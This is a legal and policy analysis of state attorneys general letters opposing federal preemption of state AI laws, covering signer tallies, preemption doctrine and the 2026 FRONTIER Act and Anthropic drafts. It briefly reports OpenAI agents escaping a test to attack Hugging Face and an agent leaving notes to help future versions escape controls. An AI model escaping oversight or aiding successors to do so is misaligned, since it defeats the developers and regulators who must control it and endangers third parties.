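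The same reasoning explains much of the September 2026 letter. A successful lawsuit against OpenAI would not bind the other labs. Nobody knows what the next generation of agents will do, which is a reason to let states add to any federal rule that does bind those labs.

The attorneys general also had an easier task in November because they could point to a bill, S. 1748. A member of Congress who wanted to satisfy them could vote for it. The September demands, as the Illinois release lists them, are not tied to any bill. Two members could both claim to support "comprehensive federal regulation" and the survival of state law but disagree about which state laws a federal law should leave in place.

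### What was new in September 2026

In September 2026, the attorneys general made federal safety rules for frontier AI their main request, and protecting state law became a condition on how Congress should write those rules. In their two 2025 letters, they had offered to work with Congress on federal regulation, but their main request was that it leave state law alone. They had not asked it to oversee the testing of AI models, investigate accidents at AI labs or slow the development of superintelligence. Other positions were not new. The attorneys general had long wanted to enforce federal AI rules, and Bonta had told Congress in November 2025 that any federal AI law should be a floor. Earlier in 2026, they had also refused to trade state law for federal rules on children's safety.

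The condition is harder to defend for frontier AI than for children's safety. Parents complain to their attorney general when an app harms their child, so a state may well hear about a new danger before Congress does. When an AI agent escapes from a test, the developer may be the only one who knows, and few attorneys general have the staff to work out what went wrong. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and each offers much the same models in every state, so one federal regulator could plausibly monitor them all.

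State frontier laws could partly offset this disadvantage. California already requires incident reports, and New York will require them from January 2027. A state could learn from these reports about an escape that the developer would rather keep quiet, and its legislature could respond before Congress did. But a federal law on frontier AI would cover the same subject, so these are the state laws that Congress would be most likely to preempt.

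## Who signed each letter, and who was missing in September 2026?

Forty attorneys general signed the May 2025 letter, 36 signed the November 2025 letter, and 26 signed in September 2026. Almost all of the decline was among Republicans. Every Democratic attorney general signed the September 2026 letter, but Oklahoma's Gentner Drummond was the only Republican state attorney general who did.

### The signers by party

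| | Signers | Democrats | Republicans | Territories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 letter | 40 | 23 | 15 | 2 |
| November 2025 letter | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |
| FCC comments, December 2025 | 23 | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| FCC comments, January 2026 | 19 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| September 2026 letter | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |

These figures use each attorney general's party at the time and count the District of Columbia among the Democrats. The territories have their own column because their attorneys general often do not fit the national parties. *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority*, from the law firm Cohen Seglias, gives the same breakdown for November 2025 and describes the three territorial signers as independents.

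Some published counts are wrong. ABC News reported that 23 states signed in September 2026, but its list has 24. The list names New York separately from the other 23, so the reporter probably left New York out of the count. Insurance Journal reported that 35 states and the District of Columbia signed in November 2025, but the signers were 32 states, the District and three territories.

### Which offices came and went

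Twenty-three offices signed all three letters to Congress. They are American Samoa; Washington, Oregon, California, Nevada, Arizona, New Mexico and Hawaii in the West; Minnesota, Wisconsin, Michigan and Illinois in the Midwest; Maine, Vermont, Massachusetts, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and New Jersey in the Northeast; and Delaware, Maryland, the District of Columbia and North Carolina further south. Another 19 signed one or two.

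| Office | May 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Yes | No | No |
| Colorado | Yes | No | Yes |
| Idaho | No | Yes | No |
| Indiana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kansas | Yes | Yes | No |
| Louisiana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mississippi | Yes | Yes | No |
| New Hampshire | Yes | Yes | No |
| North Dakota | Yes | No | No |
| Northern Mariana Islands | No | Yes | No |
| Ohio | Yes | Yes | No |
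| Oklahoma | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pennsylvania | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Carolina | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Dakota | Yes | No | No |
| Tennessee | Yes | Yes | No |
| US Virgin Islands | Yes | Yes | No |
| Utah | Yes | Yes | No |
| Virginia | Yes | No | Yes |

All 26 offices that signed in September 2026 had also signed in May 2025. The 14 that signed in May 2025 but not in September 2026 were the US Virgin Islands and 13 states with Republican attorneys general. Compared with the November 2025 letter, the September letter gained Colorado, Oklahoma and Virginia and lost 13 offices, including those of all 11 Republicans who had signed in November.

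Virginia signed in both May 2025 and September 2026, but under different attorneys general. Jason Miyares, a Republican, signed the first letter and lost re-election that November to Jay Jones, a Democrat. Miyares was still in office when the November letter went out but did not sign it. Jones took over in January 2026 and signed in September. So Drummond is the only one of the 15 Republicans from May 2025 who also signed in September 2026. New Jersey also changed attorneys general in January 2026, but both were Democrats.

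### How bipartisan the September coalition was

The Illinois Attorney General called the September 2026 signers a "bipartisan coalition", which is accurate because Drummond is a Republican. Connecticut Daily Intel was more informative, saying in its subheading that the coalition included "a Republican". The November 2025 signers were also described as bipartisan, but almost a third of them were Republicans, and two of those Republicans, from Utah and New Hampshire, helped lead the effort.

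The difference matters because Republicans controlled the Congress that the attorneys general were writing to. In 2025, a Republican senator from Ohio or South Carolina who opposed the moratorium could point out that the state's Republican attorney general opposed it too. In September 2026, among Republican senators, only Oklahoma's could cite their state's Republican attorney general in support of the new demands.

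### The Republican letter to OpenAI

Many of the Republicans who did not sign the September letter were worried about the same AI agents. On 3 August 2026, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. All 15 were Republicans, according to State AG Report's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Calling for OpenAI Transparency*. Seven of Bird's colleagues came from states that had signed at least one of the 2025 letters to Congress but did not sign in September: Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Utah.

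They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, covering its internal investigation, any earlier intrusions by its models, and notes that an agent had apparently left to help future versions of itself escape OpenAI's controls. They warned that a court could penalise the company if it didn't keep these records. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely.

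The Republicans' letter was in some ways tougher than the September 2026 letter. Its signers wanted one company to stop one kind of test immediately, whereas the September signers wanted Congress to write rules for the whole industry. In the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), Bird called the incident "extremely scary" and accused OpenAI of playing it down, as the mostly Democratic coalition did seven weeks later.

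But the Republicans did not ask Congress for anything. They wrote that OpenAI might already have broken existing laws, such as those on data privacy and consumer protection, and that if the company endangered people, "State Attorneys General will step in to protect them." Soon afterwards, on 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in an investigation of its oversight and safeguards.

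Alabama, Florida, Iowa, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska and Texas, nearly half of the August signers, had signed none of the three letters to Congress against preemption. They could still lose from preemption, because an investigation like Alabama's could become much harder if Congress barred states from applying their general laws to AI companies. However, an attorney general could want to keep general consumer law and still welcome Congress overriding state laws specifically about frontier AI. The August letter therefore does not show where its signers stand on preemption.

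Drummond signed both the August and September letters, so he evidently saw no conflict between confronting OpenAI under existing law and asking Congress for new rules.

### The bipartisan task force

North Carolina's Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, and Utah's Derek Brown, a Republican, announced an AI task force on 13 November 2025, less than two weeks before they helped lead the November letter. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025), the task force would identify new AI problems, develop "basic safeguards" for developers to follow, and give attorneys general a standing forum to coordinate their responses. OpenAI and Microsoft were partners. The law firm Crowell's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) says the Attorney General Alliance,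 a bipartisan nonprofit, was also involved.

Jackson and Brown agreed that states should act without waiting for the federal government. Jackson said that Congress had not put basic protections in place "and we can't wait". Brown wanted attorneys general to work together to prevent abuses of AI before they happened. Neither position requires federal legislation, because a task force can recommend safeguards to developers and attorneys general can sue under state law if a developer's carelessness harms someone.

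Ten months later, Jackson signed the September 2026 letter and Brown did not. Brown had signed the August letter against OpenAI, his own task force's partner, so he was willing to confront the company. He and Jackson had agreed that states should be free to regulate AI, but their agreement left open what Congress should do.

### Why the Republicans may have stayed away

None of the missing offices appears to have explained its absence, so any explanation has to rest on indirect evidence.

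They may have declined to sign because they disliked the request for federal regulation. In 2025, a Republican who wanted Washington to leave the states alone could readily sign. In September 2026, the same attorney general would also have had to support federal oversight of safety testing and international cooperation to slow AI development. An objection to either request would be enough to keep someone from signing, since signers have to accept the whole text. Idaho's Raúl Labrador, who signed in November 2025 but not in September 2026, had said that he would never support federal limits on how a state protects its citizens.

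This fits the August letter, in which Republicans demanded action from OpenAI but not from Congress. But most Republican attorneys general do not object to federal technology rules in general. In November 2026, the National Association of Attorneys General announced that 45 attorneys general had backed the federal standards for online platforms in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act. Even if all 26 September signers joined that letter, 19 other offices must have signed it. At most four of those were territories, so at least 15 were states whose Republican attorneys general had not signed in September. If they declined to sign in September because of federal regulation, they probably objected to the kind of regulation or its subject.

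Party politics may also have played a part. The Trump administration had rejected calls for federal AI regulation, and the midterm elections were six weeks away. New York's Letitia James, who led the letter, had sued Trump for fraud before he returned to office. But 11 Republicans had signed the November 2025 letter even though James also helped lead that one and Trump had publicly called for a single federal standard a week earlier. Connecticut's William Tong attacked Trump only in his own statement on the day of the release, too late to affect who signed.

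The FCC comments are better evidence that something changed before September. Three weeks after 11 Republicans signed the November 2025 letter, Tennessee and Utah were the only Republican states to join Arizona, California and others in the December filing. In January, only Tennessee joined California, Colorado and other states. Neither filing asked for federal regulation, so Republicans can't have stayed away because they disliked it. Trump had just signed his executive order against state AI laws, and opposing the FCC meant opposing an agency carrying out his policy.

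That does not prove that Republicans were afraid of Trump. New York was also missing from both FCC filings, and James was presumably not trying to please him. Eighteen offices joined both filings, five joined only the first, and Michigan joined only the second. Regulatory Oversight notes that the two documents are so similar that an office's reasons for joining only one may have had nothing to do with their content. An office may have missed a deadline or decided that its colleagues were already making the argument well enough.

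The September 2026 letter almost certainly did not go through the National Association of Attorneys General, because the association requires two Republican sponsors before it will circulate a letter and only one Republican state attorney general signed this one. Some Republican offices may therefore never have received an invitation to sign.

The organisers also worked quickly. They quoted a statement that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger made in September, so the final text was at most about three weeks old when they released it. A small office might not have had time to consider so many demands, which could explain the absence of the US Virgin Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands better than party politics does.

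But the organisers may have skipped the association's process because they could not find a second Republican sponsor. In that case, the way they collected signatures would be a result of the disagreement rather than its cause. Bipartisan letters were still possible that month. On 29 September, NAAG announced that 45 attorneys general had urged Congress to fund security for the Supreme Court.

So few Republicans signed probably mainly because of the letter's content. Its requests to the federal government went much further than those in either 2025 letter, and the Republican letter in August had already given several of the missing attorneys general another way to respond to the Hugging Face attack. The September letter was also organised in a rush, mostly by Democrats, which may have widened the partisan gap. Testing these explanations would require knowing which Republican offices received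 the text and whether any of them asked for changes.

### What a missing signature says about preemption

An attorney general who did not sign may still oppose preemption. Colorado's Phil Weiser was the only Democrat missing from the November 2025 letter, but he wrote to Congress separately, warning that a long, broad moratorium risked giving companies immunity when they used AI to cause harm. Arkansas's Tim Griffin, a Republican, did not sign in November either, although he had praised the removal of the moratorium from the budget bill, according to Cohen Seglias.

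Among the states missing in September 2026, Tennessee has the clearest record of opposing preemption. It signed both 2025 letters and was the only state with a Republican attorney general to join both FCC filings. Its attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, also objected to preemption in the House's children's safety bill. His absence in September 2026 is very weak evidence that he supports preemption, since that letter also asked for federal AI testing and an international slowdown.

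The September signers also cannot count him as a supporter of their whole demand. A Republican who wants states to keep their laws on deepfakes and children's chatbots might still accept a single federal rule for testing frontier models. The 2025 letters do not show whether he would, because neither proposal included a federal testing rule.

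## What would a federal law have to say to meet the demand, and do the bills in Congress say it?

The attorneys general want a federal AI law to leave state law in force and to let state officials enforce the federal rules. Congress has often let states enforce federal law, so the enforcement provision would need little new drafting. Preserving state law is harder, because courts sometimes hold that a federal statute preempts state law despite a clause meant to protect it. The main AI safety bill in the House would let state attorneys general sue under the federal rules, but it would override much of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier AI developers.

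### A 15-day federal deadline and New York's 72 hours

New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would have given them 15 days to report the same incidents to a federal agency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress passed such a deadline, whether New York could still enforce its 72-hour rule would depend on what Congress wrote about state law.

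If Congress wrote nothing about preemption, New York's rule would probably survive, but perhaps only after a lawsuit. A developer can obey both laws by reporting to New York on the third day and to the federal agency by the fifteenth, so it could not claim that compliance was impossible. It would have to argue that Congress had occupied the whole field of frontier AI safety, or that New York's deadline obstructed what Congress was trying to do. The second argument would depend on why Congress chose 15 days. If Congress wanted engineers to spend the first two weeks containing the problem instead of writing to regulators, a court might side with the developer. If 15 days was only the longest delay Congress would tolerate, an earlier report to New York would not obstruct that goal.

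An express ban on state reporting rules would leave only the federal deadline. New York could no longer enforce its 72-hour deadline, and the developer could wait until the fifteenth day to tell any government. Even then, New York might not learn of the incident unless Congress required the federal agency to share the report.

Congress could instead keep the 15-day deadline as a minimum standard and let states require reports sooner. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 takes this approach in consumer finance, where a state law is not "inconsistent" with the federal rules if it protects consumers more. New York would argue that hearing about a dangerous incident sooner protects the public more. A developer could reply that hurried reports are often wrong, and that circulating details of a security flaw before anyone has fixed it is risky. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that an earlier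 deadline always counts as greater protection.

The remaining choice is a savings clause, such as "nothing in this Act preempts state law". On its face, this would protect New York's rule completely. It would be a good answer to the claim that Congress had occupied the field, but it might not defeat the claim that New York's deadline obstructs the federal one.

### Savings clauses in court

The car safety law in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the airbag case, had a savings clause. The clause provided that complying with a federal safety standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law judges develop through their decisions. Alexis Geier sued Honda under common law, so the clause seemed to cover her claim.

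The Supreme Court accepted that the savings clause kept the law's express preemption clause from applying to her suit. But five of the nine justices held that the savings clause did not prevent ordinary conflict preemption. They reasoned that Congress would not have wanted to preserve lawsuits that defeated federal safety standards, such as the rule giving carmakers a choice of restraints.

The Supreme Court was more favorable to state law in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. She sued the drug's maker, Wyeth, for not warning strongly enough against the injection method the clinic used. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable under state law because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug's label.

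The Court ruled for Levine, six to three. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning before the agency finished reviewing the change, so it could have obeyed both state and federal law. The Court also rejected the argument that her suit obstructed federal policy. Congress had known about lawsuits like hers for decades without barring them, and in 1962 it had provided that new federal drug rules would displace state law only in a "direct and positive conflict". The Court gave little weight to the agency's recent declaration that such suits interfered with its work, partly because the agency had not given the states a chance to comment.

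The two savings clauses were worded differently, but the bigger difference was between the federal rules. The Court saw the airbag rule as a balance that state law could upset and the drug label as a minimum that state law could add to. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would be safer from preemption if Congress described its own deadline as a minimum requirement. New York's reporting rule is a statute, so it would also need a broader savings clause than the one in *Geier*, which mentioned only common law.

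### Wording that would satisfy the attorneys general

To meet the demand, Congress would have to include a clause protecting state law from the whole Act and from any federal regulations issued under it. The clause would have to cover both state AI statutes and general laws, such as consumer protection laws. It should also address *Geier* by providing that a state rule does not conflict with a federal one merely because it is stricter, earlier or additional.

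The federal Controlled Substances Act is a partial model. Congress disclaimed any intent to occupy the field and left state drug law in force unless there is a "positive conflict" between state and federal law, so that the two "cannot consistently stand together". But courts have disagreed about whether this wording rules out preemption of state laws that obstruct federal policy. An AI statute would be clearer if it preempted state law only where a company could not physically obey both laws.

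Even this would fall short of the "prohibition on preemption" that the Illinois Attorney General described. Suppose a state orders a developer to publish its report on an incident, and a federal agency orders the developer to keep the report secret because it explains how to attack a power grid. The developer cannot obey both orders, and a literal prohibition on preemption would let the state's order prevail.

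Congress has gone almost that far for insurance. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, state insurance law generally prevails over federal statutes that are not specifically about insurance. Congress is unlikely to do the same for a technology that the attorneys general describe as a threat to national security, and the attorneys general may not expect it to. A clause that preserved every state rule a company could obey without breaking federal law would give them nearly everything they need.

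### Can incident response be uniform if state rules differ?

The same example shows why the attorneys general's demand for a "uniform" federal response to incidents is awkward. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that its agents have escaped from a test. If New York's rule survives alongside a federal 15-day deadline, the developer must tell New York by 4 March but could wait until 16 March to tell the federal agency. New York could spend those twelve days investigating the incident or warning the public before the agency meant to lead the response knew about it. A ban on state reporting rules would close this gap, but only by leaving New York uninformed during those days too.

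Congress could do better by requiring developers to send the federal agency a copy of any incident report they send to a state, at the same time. New York would keep its deadline, and the federal agency would get each report as soon as a state did. Under California's frontier AI law, the state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then satisfies California's. With both provisions in place, a developer could write one report and send it everywhere by the earliest deadline.

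Publication is harder to reconcile. The attorneys general want federal investigators to publish what they find, but the investigators might reasonably wait until other labs have fixed the same flaw. A state that published first could expose the flaw before then. The states would probably have to compromise, perhaps by agreeing not to release technical details during a federal investigation. That would be a much smaller concession than giving up the right to receive the report.

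### How Congress lets states enforce federal law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 is one model for concurrent enforcement. If a website breaks the Federal Trade Commission's rules on collecting children's data, a state attorney general can sue it in federal court on behalf of the state's residents. The attorney general must send the commission written notice and a copy of the complaint before filing the suit, or at the time of filing if earlier notice isn't feasible. The commission can then intervene, argue its view of the law and appeal. If the commission has already sued the company, a state cannot begin its own federal case over the same violation until the commission's case ends.

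Dodd-Frank restricts state attorneys general less. An attorney general who sues under it must notify the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can intervene and move the case to federal court, but the state can sue even if the bureau is already doing so. Congress also specified that this power does not limit an attorney general's ability to sue under state law. States can enforce the bureau's regulations against national banks, but not the statute itself.

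Notice and intervention address a reasonable concern. If 50 attorneys general enforced the same federal rule without telling the responsible agency, courts might interpret the rule in several different ways before the agency had explained it. Both statutes let the agency explain its view but not veto the suit. A veto would defeat one of the main purposes of concurrent enforcement, which is to let states act when a federal agency won't.

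Dodd-Frank lets states set stricter rules, but the children's privacy act bars state liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal rules. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this wording still allows state claims that match the federal rules, though whether it also allows stricter state rules is less certain. If Congress copied the whole children's privacy model for frontier AI, the attorneys general would get their power to sue and New York might still lose its 72-hour rule.

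### The proposals of 2026

The White House does not appear to have published its own bill. In March 2026 it gave Congress a framework that asked for preemption of state laws imposing "undue burdens", according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Congress would have to turn that political aim into a legal test, because the phrase doesn't establish whether a 72-hour deadline is an undue burden. The other main proposals are more specific.

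| Proposal | Do state frontier AI laws survive? | Can state attorneys general enforce the federal rules? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June) | Mostly not, for three years | Yes, if they opt in | Discussion draft; its sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act from it |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Mostly not, with no end date | Yes, if they opt in, but a federal suit halts theirs | Introduced in the House, with no reported committee vote |
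| Anthropic's draft (October) | Mostly not | No such power reported | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who helped draft the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who opposed it, released this draft on 4 June 2026. It combined federal rules for frontier AI with a three-year limit on state law, so it avoided the attorneys general's main objection to the moratorium.

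Under the draft bill quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, states could not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft exempted laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. It also exempted general laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, so a state could still have sued a company for deceiving customers about its chatbot.

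The distinction between development and deployment would have been hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois to lose the most, but it said chatbot laws could also be affected. A law on how a company offers a chatbot to the public would probably have survived, but one that required the company to train the chatbot differently might not have.

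New York could have argued that its 72-hour rule still applied to incidents involving models already on the market. Its argument would have been much weaker for an escape during testing, which happens before deployment. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face, so the draft would have been most likely to displace New York's rule in the kind of case that later prompted the attorneys general to write to Congress. The developer would have had 15 days to report such an escape to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

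On enforcement, the draft was closer to what the attorneys general wanted. Its sponsors wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and take enforcement action. But if the federal government brought its own suit, the state's case would be put on hold, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

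The draft had opponents on several sides. The Washington Examiner reported that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called its preemption a "non-starter". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought the draft's safety framework was the best yet proposed in Congress, but his *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) judged the draft "net-negative as written" because it preempted so much state law.

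### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face reported the attack, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The FRONTIER Act is now the main AI safety bill before Congress.

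Under the preemption clause in Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosing how they handle catastrophic risks, having outsiders audit that work, and reporting incidents to a government. These are the main subjects of the state frontier AI laws. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for this limit.

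The bill does not define "new," which leaves some doubt about whether it would preempt existing laws. New York could argue that a duty already on its books is not new, so the bill would only stop states from adding more. A developer would answer that any duty beyond those in the federal Act is new. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the bill would preempt the frontier AI laws of all three states. The sponsors probably intended this, but a state defending its law would certainly dispute it.

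The bill may also stop states from regulating companies to which it gives no federal duties. Its reporting duty applies only to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But its ban on state reporting rules covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds or trains a model. If a small company's AI agent ran out of control and deleted its customers' files, the company might not have to report the incident to the federal government because its model was too small, yet a state could not require a report either. A court might avoid this result by relying on the ban's heading, which refers to "frontier AI incident reporting".

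This gap could grow, because the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Raising it would release some developers from federal duties without giving the states any power back.

#### What the bill saves

Under the FRONTIER Act's long savings clause, states could protect children from AI, decide how their own agencies buy and use it, and keep general laws that do not target AI developers. They could also use consumer protection, privacy and civil rights law to regulate companies that deploy AI, as long as they did not place duties on developers concerning a model's development, training, evaluation or release. The clause would protect much of what the attorneys general defended in 2025, including their ordinary laws against deception.

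However, the clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only Section 9 and does not expressly prevent the rest of the Act from preempting state law by implication. Suppose a federally licensed auditor approves a developer's safety practices, the model causes a disaster anyway, and a state sues the developer under its general negligence law. The developer could cite *Geier* and argue that a verdict against it would upset the balance federal regulators had struck. The state might well win, since the bill does not give developers immunity for passing an audit. Replacing "this section" with "this Act" would give the state a better defence, and stating that the federal standards are minimums would help more.

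Some state laws are neither clearly banned nor clearly protected. For example, a law requiring developers to be able to shut down a model quickly is not about disclosure, audits or reporting, so Section 9 does not clearly forbid it. But the savings clause covers deployment, and this law places a duty on developers, so the clause does not clearly protect it either. A court would have to decide whether Congress had left the states room to pass it.

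A provision outside Section 9 would also preempt state law, by making the licensed auditors immune from almost all state lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. An injured person could sue an auditor only under a new federal claim, and only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The immunity may be meant to persuade companies to take on the risky job of auditing.

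#### Incident reports and state enforcement

The bill's reporting rules are much closer to New York's law than the June draft's were. A developer would have to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. Loss of control of a frontier model counts as such an incident, so the bill would probably cover an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the reports.

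New York would therefore lose less than it would under the 15-day example. It could get much the same information on nearly the same timetable, and a developer would have to write only one report. But New York would give up the power to change the rule. If a 72-hour deadline proved too long for agents that can do serious damage in an afternoon, only Congress could shorten it.

The arrangement is uniform but not very transparent. The reports would be confidential. The Under Secretary would send Congress and the president an annual summary, starting by January 2028, with the incidents anonymised and combined. The attorneys general asked for public findings that other labs could learn from. Even if Congress published the summary, those labs could not use it to find out how a particular agent had escaped.

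A state attorney general who had opted in could sue for an injunction and for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The bill's rules on notice and federal intervention closely resemble those in the children's privacy act, but it goes further in protecting federal control. If the US attorney general sued after a state had begun its case, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended, and would resume only if the federal claims ended without a binding resolution on the merits.

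An administration that wanted to protect a developer could sue the developer, use this rule to freeze the states' cases, and accept a cheap settlement. The states could still sue under any general state laws that applied, but they might lose the chance to collect the federal penalties. The children's privacy act avoids this weakness because it stops states from starting a case while a federal one is pending but does not halt a case they have already begun.

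The opt-in could be another obstacle. Under the FRONTIER Act, attorneys general opt in "pursuant to" regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. A court might reject that argument, since Congress plainly meant the states to have a role. Still, Congress could remove the doubt by changing "may" to "shall" and setting a deadline.

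The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. States would have no part in enforcing the suspension, because only the US attorney general could sue a company for defying it. This falls short of the "full authority" to enforce federal protections that the state attorneys general demanded, though there are good reasons to want one official in charge of an emergency. At the state level, the bill also gives enforcement powers only to attorneys general, while the Illinois release asked for them on behalf of "state officials".

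### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would preempt state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. New York would lose its 72-hour rule, much as it would under the FRONTIER Act.

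Anthropic's draft would limit states more than the FRONTIER Act in one respect: it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of a catastrophic risk, according to Hashim. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Neither Stanciuc nor Hashim mentions any power for state attorneys general to enforce the draft's rules.

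The draft would also be harder to strengthen later. Hashim writes that the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so with the state laws gone, stronger rules would need another act of Congress. Losing the state laws would therefore be more serious than under a bill that let a federal agency update the rules.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days, writing that any preemption on AI safety should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the draft preserved state common law on liability and favoured the states wherever its wording was ambiguous. Such a rule on ambiguity could help a state in a case like *Geier*, depending on how Anthropic worded it.

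Stanciuc reported that Cimino also called Anthropic's preemption wording "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. The revision would make clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. But Cimino still supported common federal standards for incident reporting and for disclosing test results, so the revision would be unlikely to preserve New York's deadline or meet the attorneys general's demand. No revised text appears to have been published by early December.

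### Where Congress stands

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went first to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which had approved the moratorium in 2025, and also to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action in early September, and neither committee appears to have voted on the bill since.

None of the four congressional leaders appears to have replied publicly to the attorneys general. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it two months before the September 2026 letter, so it is not a reply. Congress could satisfy the attorneys general on state law by removing the bill's ban in Section 9, dropping the auditors' immunity from state suits, and extending the savings clause to the whole Act. The federal testing and reporting rules could stay much as they are.

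The difficulty is getting the votes. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about passing an AI law that doesn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. Those members may vote for safety rules only if the law also includes preemption. Roy's objection to the June draft shows that preemption can also lose votes, including Republican ones.

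## Should state AI laws survive a strong federal law?

The attorneys general who signed the September 2026 letter asked Congress for a law with expert-led safety tests, prompt incident reports and published findings. They say California, New York and Illinois should still enforce their own frontier AI laws if Congress passes one. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, argued in November 2025 that a good enough federal law should displace most state regulation of AI. The Trump administration, several large developers and the US Chamber of Commerce want one national standard, and the administration wants it to be "minimally burdensome".

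### What state laws would add

Supporters of keeping state AI laws alongside a strong federal law argue that states act faster than Congress, hear complaints first, add enforcement capacity, and try out rules that Congress can later copy.

The history of privacy law supports the claim about speed. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a House committee approved a federal privacy bill in 2022, but it went no further, and a second failed in 2024 in a dispute over whether individuals could sue. By January 2026, twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws in force. But states can be slow to put their laws into effect. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect.

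A strong federal law might also create an agency that could update its rules without going back to Congress. States would then be faster only if the agency was slow or unwilling to act.

States hear some complaints first, at least about products already on sale. Weiser told Congress that he had met parents whose children died by suicide or overdose after using social media and AI chatbots. States' capacity to enforce the law is a reason to let them sue under the federal rules, and Congress could allow that without keeping separate state laws.

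Some recent evidence supports the claim about experiments. California's Rob Bonta wrote in his 2025 letter that state policies have "often served as the model for subsequent federal legislation", and the House bills on frontier AI look like examples. The June 2026 draft used California's deadlines for reporting incidents, and the FRONTIER Act uses New York's 72-hour deadline.

However, nobody yet knows which deadline works better. California's law was six months old when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced their bill, and New York's does not take effect until January 2027. If Congress preempts both laws soon, nobody will be able to compare the reports engineers write in three days with those written in fifteen. This is a good reason to delay preemption, but it would become weaker after a few years of results.

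Some scholars expect the states to resolve their differences themselves. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Government Technology that states would borrow from one another and refine their laws as they learned what worked. Hung (2026), drawing on telecommunications, self-driving cars and data privacy, favours sharing authority between the federal government and the states over excluding the states.

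### Weiser's condition for preemption

Weiser helped lead the May 2025 letter against the moratorium (Colorado Attorney General, 2025). Yet six months later he told congressional leaders that the best framework would "in most areas, preempt state authority" and have state attorneys general enforce uniform federal standards. He supported this only if the framework was "robust and protective", and he thought broad preemption would be a mistake until Congress had written such a framework.

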